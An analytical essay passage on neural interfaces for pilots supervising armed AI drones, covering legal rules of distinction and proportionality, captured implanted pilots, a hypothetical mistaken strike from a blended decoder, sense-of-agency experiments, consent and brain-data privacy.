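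The essay's example of a bad compromise is Microsoft's use of "digital escorts", which involved neither AI nor great speed. Microsoft hired the escorts in the United States to enter code changes that engineers in China had written, in order to comply with Pentagon restrictions on foreign access to sensitive systems. The escorts could refuse at any moment, but they often didn't understand the changes and so had no basis for refusing.

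Missile defence only partly fits the author's narrow class. A shot can't be undone, as the Patriot crews found, but there are few kinds of target, the weapon stays near what it protects, and waiting can kill hundreds of people. These conditions support automatic fire under rules that people have tested and can suspend, but not the same freedom for a weapon that roams a city looking for vehicles. The author acknowledges that the evidence needed to trust most new autonomous weapons doesn't exist yet.

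In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, two other members of the War College's faculty, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, draw on repeated wargames to argue that machines may rush people into decisions that are efficient in the moment but disastrous for the war as a whole. Their warning is compatible with letting Phalanx fire by itself, because a ship may have only six seconds to stop a missile, while its government can usually take hours to decide whether to strike the country that launched it.

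## A pilot supervising armed drones through a neural interface

A fighter pilot whose drones attack targets on land has to tell a rocket launcher from a lorry carrying pipes, often while under fire. This is harder than the task of a ship's captain, who can set firing rules in advance partly because few harmless objects at sea behave like missiles. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Christian Enemark of the University of Southampton concludes that the pilot should not supervise the drones through a neural interface.

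A "loyal wingman" is an armed drone that flies beside a crewed jet and uses AI to steer, search and pick out targets. As Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall envisioned up to five of these drones for each jet and compared the pilot to a quarterback who calls the plays. The pilot would tell the drones where to fly and what to look for, and could take over from the AI if something went wrong.

### A faster way to stop a mistake

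Enemark accepts that an interface could save lives. A drone's AI might mistake an airliner for an enemy bomber and start to launch a missile. The pilot's brain would react before the pilot's hand could reach a button, so an interface might cancel the launch sooner. The alternatives he considers also have problems. Leaving the decision to the AI gives up human control, and slowing the AI down may let the enemy act first. Drugs can keep a pilot alert, but they take time to work and can't carry data.

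The interface probably wouldn't save much time. Using brain and muscle signals together saved 0.13 seconds in the Berlin braking simulator. Enemark notes that satellite links delay a distant drone operator by a few seconds. If flying beside the drones removes two seconds of that delay, it saves about fifteen times as much time as the interface does. The drones could also give the pilot extra seconds to decide. According to the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the designers of Fury, an American wingman drone, want it to draw fire and extend the range of the pilot's sensors.

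An interface that could only stop attacks would be easier to justify than one that could also start them. A mistaken order to fire can kill someone, while a mistaken order to stop usually wastes a few seconds, unless the shot was protecting the pilot. The software could therefore act on a fairly uncertain signal to stop. Gielas describes a possible signal called an error-related potential, a brain response that appears when people see a machine make a mistake. Researchers have used it in early experiments to correct robots. But the pilot has to recognise the mistake first, and a pilot who believes the AI's label for the airliner won't recognise it.

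### The captured pilot

Enemark weighs this benefit against two dangers: captors might refuse to spare a pilot with an implant, and the pilot might stop exercising independent judgement.

Implants could endanger captured pilots because the law protects prisoners on the understanding that they no longer pose a threat. A pilot can hand over a pistol but not an implant, which might still summon an armed drone. Enemark argues that captors who could not jam the signal might reasonably keep treating the pilot as a threat, and either kill the pilot or remove the device by force. Captors who merely suspected that pilots had implants might harm every pilot they caught.

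The argument applies only to implants, since captors can take away a headset. Captors might be able to hold a pilot with an implant in a shielded room, and any drone nearby will eventually run out of fuel. A prisoner with a hidden radio could also call in a strike, but that doesn't entitle the captors to shoot the prisoner instead of taking the radio. *A cyborg soldier is a soldier like any other*, a reply to an earlier article about a "telepath pilot", contends that such a pilot is still entitled to protection, and that the difficulty is identifying who has an implant.

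Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, suggest a procedure for surrender. The soldier would declare the implant and switch it off, and the captors would check that it had stopped transmitting, perhaps without reading its data. They expect the check to be the hardest part because of the security risks. An unconscious pilot can't switch the implant off, and it might keep sending headquarters whatever it picked up.

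A pilot could pretend to surrender while silently directing a strike. This is perfidy under the laws of war, and it is easier to commit with a weapon nobody can see. The danger Enemark describes is real, but a reliable off switch that the enemy can check would remove most of it.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

The legal rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take every feasible precaution to check the target and spare civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to review new weapons before using them.

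In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke (2025) applies these rules to two designs for an armed ground vehicle that a soldier controls through an implant. In the first, the soldier looks through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and imagines pressing a button. In the second, the soldier watches a rapid series of images, and the gun fires as soon as the soldier's brain responds to a target. Koecke concludes that only the first design is lawful.

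One of her examples, from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, shows why. A man without a uniform shoots a wolf that took one of his goats, and to a nearby platoon he looks like an attacker. A soldier with the imagined button can wait to see what he does next, whereas with the automatic design the gun may already have fired. In a 2017 experiment that Koecke cites, people viewing rapid images had to engage everyone with a gun and no one else. The median error rates were between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up, and the task didn't include armed people who should be spared, like the goat owner.

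Proportionality raises a similar problem. The legal scholar Gregor Noll thinks that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires an inner argument in words, which a flash of brain activity can't supply. Koecke doubts that soldiers in the heat of combat reason like that. She objects instead that the soldier can't predict or veto the result. Letting the same soldier decide consciously is a feasible precaution, and an army that chose the automatic design would be neglecting it.

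Koecke assumes that the brain responds to a target before the pilot is aware of it. This is disputed, but her conclusion only requires that noticing a target is different from deciding to fire.

She also gives two replies to the argument that faster combat makes the automatic design necessary. A ban would apply to both sides, so neither would fall behind, and an army can't cite a pace it created as an excuse. The first reply assumes the enemy obeys the law, and the second doesn't apply to an army whose enemy sets the pace. Even so, such an army would gain more speed from a fully autonomous weapon.

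Koecke is too quick to conclude that conscious control raises no legal problems. The soldier in her example picks targets unaided, whereas the pilot in Enemark's gets them from an AI. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that a weapon normally carries out its user's intention, but an interface that feeds warnings into the brain can affect the intention itself. They think the legal review may therefore have to cover how accurate the warnings are and how they affect the soldier's behaviour.

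States disagree about how much such a review covers. According to the Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?*, the American definition of a "means of warfare" includes personnel, while the French and British definitions are narrower. Koecke argues that the soldier becomes part of a weapon system but not a weapon, because the soldier can still choose and switch the interface off. On her view, the soldier keeps a combatant's legal status.

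### One mistaken strike

Suppose a pilot is supervising four drones above a road that the enemy uses to move missile launchers. One drone films a lorry with a tall metal frame on its back. The AI labels it a launcher and offers the pilot two options, to attack or to send the drone closer. The pilot is unsure and wants a closer look.

The decoder analyses the pilot's brain activity and gives "look" a score of 0.6 and "attack" a score of 0.4. Because brain signals are noisy, the engineers have designed the software to combine these scores with a forecast of what the pilot will want:

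combined score = *w* × brain score + (1 − *w*) × forecast,

where *w* is the weight given to the brain. Pilots have usually attacked after seeing this label, so the forecast gives "attack" 0.9 and "look" 0.1. With *w* at 0.5, "attack" scores 0.65 and "look" 0.35. The drone fires, and kills two people who were drilling a well.

| Step | What happened | What might have prevented the deaths |
|---|---|---|
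| Identifying the target | The AI mistook a drilling rig for a launcher | Training and testing on civilian vehicles |
| Intention | The pilot wanted a closer look | Nothing, because the pilot chose well |
| Decoding | The forecast outweighed the brain signal | Keeping forecasts out of weapon commands |
| Action | The drone fired at once | A separate confirmation |
| Override | The pilot noticed too late | A delay, or a missile that the pilot could divert |

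A decoder of this kind is a form of shared control, which blends the user's intention with help from a machine. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), direct control by brain signals alone is slow and tiring, especially for complicated tasks, but badly calibrated help can be erratic or wrong. Someone using a prosthetic arm can see it go the wrong way and correct it, but a pilot can't correct a missile that has already hit.

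It would be hard to call the pilot a criminal. As Lubell and Al-Khateeb explain, criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and this pilot intended only to look. Blame might still be fair if the pilot knew that the system made such mistakes and used it anyway, or had time to stop the missile and didn't try. The engineers chose the weight, the testers accepted it and a commander deployed the system, but each may have acted reasonably on what they knew. The pilot's country could be legally responsible for the strike even if no individual committed a crime.

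Investigators would first have to find out what the pilot wanted. Gielas warns that a decoder makes it harder to tell whether a killing resulted from the user's intention, a malfunction or a flaw in the software. If the log recorded only "attack, 0.65", the pilot would appear to have ordered the strike. Engineers should store the brain score and the forecast separately, so that the log would show that the forecast determined the outcome. Even then, a score of 0.6 for "look" could mean that the pilot clearly wanted to look but the sensor was poor, or that the pilot was wavering.

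Gielas suggests that an interface could also record stress and mental workload, to help investigators judge whether an action was deliberate and informed. These records could support a pilot's claim to have been overwhelmed. But investigators couldn't determine the pilot's intent from these records alone, since a pilot can make a mistake while calm or give a deliberate order under stress.

A separate confirmation before each attack would do more to prevent such deaths. Suppose a better decoder mistakes "look" for "attack" once in 1,000 times, and the pilot asks for a closer look 200 times in a mission. The chance of at least one false attack is

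1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

If the pilot must confirm each attack, the chance of a mistaken attack falls to about 0.02 per cent, assuming the decoder misreads confirmations as rarely as it misreads the first command and the two errors are independent. Confirming could take more time than the interface saves, but the pilot could do it with an ordinary switch.

### How the interface could change the pilot's mind

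Even a perfect decoder wouldn't have saved the well-diggers if the pilot had trusted the label and ordered the attack. Enemark's objection about moral agency concerns this kind of failure, and it applies to headsets as well as implants.

Enemark claims that people have meaningful control of a weapon only if they can judge what its AI proposes and override it in time. Automation bias already makes that difficult, and he thinks information overload would make it harder. A two-way interface would send the AI's data directly to the pilot's brain instead of a screen. The pilot might come to feel "at one" with the AI, and the idea of overriding it would then no longer make sense. Enemark argues that human judgement would then have no independent influence on the weapon.

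The argument doesn't apply to an interface that only reads brain signals, because its user would still see the AI's advice on a screen. It is also untested, because no existing device can put a drone's view of a battlefield into a pilot's brain. And feeling at one with a machine doesn't always stop people from judging it. Experienced drivers may feel that way about a car and still notice when the brakes are soft.

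An interface could also influence the pilot in subtler ways. In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamienski describes a "closed-loop" device that monitors the brain, detects a state such as anxiety or overload, and stimulates the brain to correct it. Doctors already use such implants to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. He compares the effect on a soldier's thinking to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before its writer notices. If the device reduced the pilot's anxiety, the pilot might feel more confident that the lorry was a launcher without having any new evidence.

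Kamienski tests this idea against three views of autonomy. On the traditional view, people act autonomously if they act intentionally, understand what they are doing and are free from undue control. He doesn't think the device could implant a goal, but pilots might not understand why they made a decision. On the second view, autonomy depends on whether people feel that their actions are their own, and some patients with brain stimulators have said they felt like machines. On the third view, autonomy depends on a person's relations with others. If an AI is one of those others, it is harder to say who is responsible for a joint decision.

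Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine commanders also using the device to make a soldier more alert from a distance, or to influence the soldier's decisions by stimulating the brain or releasing hormones. They think a commander who did this might be as responsible for the result as one who gave a direct order, while the soldier's own guilt might be reduced. Even monitoring could increase commanders' liability, because if a soldier's brain data showed warning signs of a war crime, a court might find that the commander should have known.

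The AI also affects what the pilot notices. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe a system that detects a threat the soldier has seen but not consciously noticed, and sends a warning to the brain. They compare it to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". The comparison is fair, except that soldiers know when a comrade is shouting and which comrades tend to panic. A warning that felt like the soldier's own hunch would be harder to discount. If the AI were trained on data from earlier wars in one region, it might associate certain ethnic groups with the enemy, and the soldier could experience that bias as instinct.

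People tend to rely more on advice when it is usually good. Kamienski cites research by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 per cent of the time. This is alarming and shows that advice can overwhelm judgement. But the AI was not connected to anyone's brain, so the research does not show whether a neural interface would make this worse.

### Whether users can tell what they control

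Experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions, offer some evidence on Enemark's prediction. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clenching a hand. An EEG cap read their brain signals. The researchers then delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds and, for eight participants, also reversed its direction on half the main trials. In a separate condition, the cursor moved at random. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control.

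They felt less control when the cursor didn't follow their decoded brain activity, so they could detect some interference. But if their own control was poor and the interference happened to move the cursor the right way, they could feel strongly in control, and more so as the interference grew. They seem to have judged their control largely by whether the cursor went where they wanted.

A pilot might make the same mistake. If the AI usually did what the pilot wanted, the pilot could feel in control while contributing very little, and might notice this only when the AI did something unwelcome. This supports Enemark's worry about a pilot who rarely disagrees with the drones. It also suggests a pilot could still object to an obviously wrong action, though possibly too late. The experiment sent nothing into the brain, so it can't show whether people would mistake an AI's judgement for their own.

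*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a paralysed man who had a 96-electrode implant. He tried to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb, and a sleeve stimulated his muscles to make the movement. The researchers sometimes made the sleeve produce the opposite movement, and separately reversed a virtual hand he saw over his own. He consistently said that he had generated the movement when both hands did what he intended, and he said that he hadn't when both did the opposite.

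In the 210 analysed trials where what he saw and what he felt disagreed, his answers were much less predictable. They depended partly on the timing of a brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement. A pilot might be similarly uncertain about who had acted if the screen showed one thing and the interface conveyed another.

The same man also watched a rotating clock and reported when his hand had moved. His reports were typically about 500 milliseconds too early for movements he had started himself, and about 380 milliseconds too early for movements the sleeve made at random. One patient's results can't show how pilots in general would perform, but investigators should be careful with a pilot's claim to have cancelled an order just before the missile left. A 500-millisecond error is nearly four times the time the interface saved in the braking experiment.

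Instructions can also create a feeling of control. *Removal of proprioception by BCI raises a stronger body ownership illusion* cites an experiment in which people sat still and watched someone else's hands where their own would be. If they heard an instruction before each movement, they could feel that they controlled the hands. An AI that announced "turning left" just before a drone turned might give the pilot the same impression.

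Neural interfaces also deprive users of physical feedback. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021) had people move a robotic hand by imagining the movement. They note that users of such devices don't feel their own muscles move, have less reliable control and tire more easily. A pilot who pulls a trigger feels it move, which helps the pilot remember having fired. Designers could replace that feedback with a signal such as a vibration for each decoded order. They could also label the AI's suggestions so that they don't feel like the pilot's own ideas.

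### Interference, consent and brain data

An enemy who interfered with the device could corrupt the pilot's orders or injure the pilot. Lubell and Al-Khateeb consider an attack that disables hundreds of implants at once and might damage their users' brains. Some users could be medics or wounded soldiers, whom the law protects. The attackers would have to assess these effects beforehand, and the rule against unnecessary suffering might prohibit the attack even if every user were a lawful target.

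Pilots would need to understand such risks before agreeing to use an interface, but consent is difficult in an organisation whose members must follow orders. A pilot who is formally free to refuse may still expect to lose a flying job. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the US National Defense University, told Military Times in a personal capacity that service members should give "ongoing, active informed consent" and be able to withdraw without penalty. He was discussing neural data, but the principle matters even more for a device that stimulates the brain. Kamienski adds that pilots can agree to a device without being able to tell what it does to their thinking from moment to moment.

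A real right to refuse a neural interface would limit how far an armed force could rely on the technology. If the force designed a jet that only a linked pilot could manage, everyone who wanted to fly it would have to accept the link. The force would need an ordinary cockpit as a backup for pilots who refused or whose device failed.

An implant, unlike a headset, stays in the veteran's head after service until a surgeon removes it, and somebody has to maintain it until then. Giordano wants personnel to know in advance whether they will receive continuing care if something goes wrong. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that even a removable device may change the brain in ways that last after it is taken off. A fair agreement would specify before the first operation who pays for later care, for how long, and whether the veteran may keep a device that still works.

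A pilot's brain data may still exist after the device is retired and the pilot's career has ended. EEG can reveal emotions and signs of epilepsy and mild cognitive impairment. Neurable, the company studying fatigue for the Air Force, says its sensors discard data its algorithms don't need and encrypt the rest in transit. The Air Force laboratory removes names from its research data. But Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist, told Military Times that algorithms in the lab can already use EEG to narrow down a person's identity. Jared Genser, a lawyer who campaigns for the protection of brain data, expects that more of the recordings stored without names will become traceable as AI improves.

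A contract could make the pilot the legal owner of the recordings and still let the armed force copy them, so rules on access matter more than ownership. The force has a good reason to keep the record of a disputed strike, but a much weaker one to use it to decide promotions or to give it to an insurer. Munyon (2018), in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*, argues that ethical examination should start alongside the research and consider how people might use a device for purposes other than the intended one. An obvious example would be a fatigue monitor later used to test pilots' loyalty.

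### A linked pilot compared with no pilot

Many of these dangers exist without a neural interface. Screens leave things out, helmet displays draw attention to some objects and away from others, and human advisers have biases and persuade people. Nobody concludes that pilots should fly without instruments. A defender of neural interfaces can reasonably ask why information sent directly to the brain should face a stricter standard than information received through the eyes.

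Enemark quotes researchers who see the interface as a way to preserve responsibility by keeping a person in the loop to apply legal and ethical judgement. Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025), in *Re-constructing and Construing the Warfighter*, likewise argue that people altered by technology won't be obsolete in an automated war, and that humans need to remain in command. If the alternative is an unsupervised drone, even an imperfect supervisor could be an improvement.

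Suppose the AI recommends 100 strikes and is wrong about 5 of them. Without a supervisor, all 5 go ahead. A pilot with a screen who follows wrong advice 80 per cent of the time prevents one, leaving 4. If a neural interface made the pilot more trusting, and the pilot followed wrong advice 90 per cent of the time, an average of 4.5 would go ahead. The linked pilot would do worse than the pilot with a screen but better than no pilot, as long as the decoder caused fewer than one extra mistaken strike per 200 recommendations.

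If the interface let the pilot stop one more of the 5 mistaken strikes, one the pilot would stop too late by hand, 3.5 would go ahead and the linked pilot would do better than the pilot with a screen. No experiment has compared the two with armed drones, so these figures only show what an armed force would need to measure. An interface that could stop attacks but not start them would have an advantage in such a test, because a decoding error could cancel a strike but not cause one.

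The comparison with an unsupervised drone also assumes that commanders would use supervised and unsupervised drones in the same way. They might allow a supervised drone to attack in a town but forbid an unsupervised one to do so. If having a linked pilot persuaded them to approve 200 strikes instead of 100, the same error rate of 4.5 per cent would produce 9 mistaken strikes, compared with 5 from the 100 unsupervised strikes.
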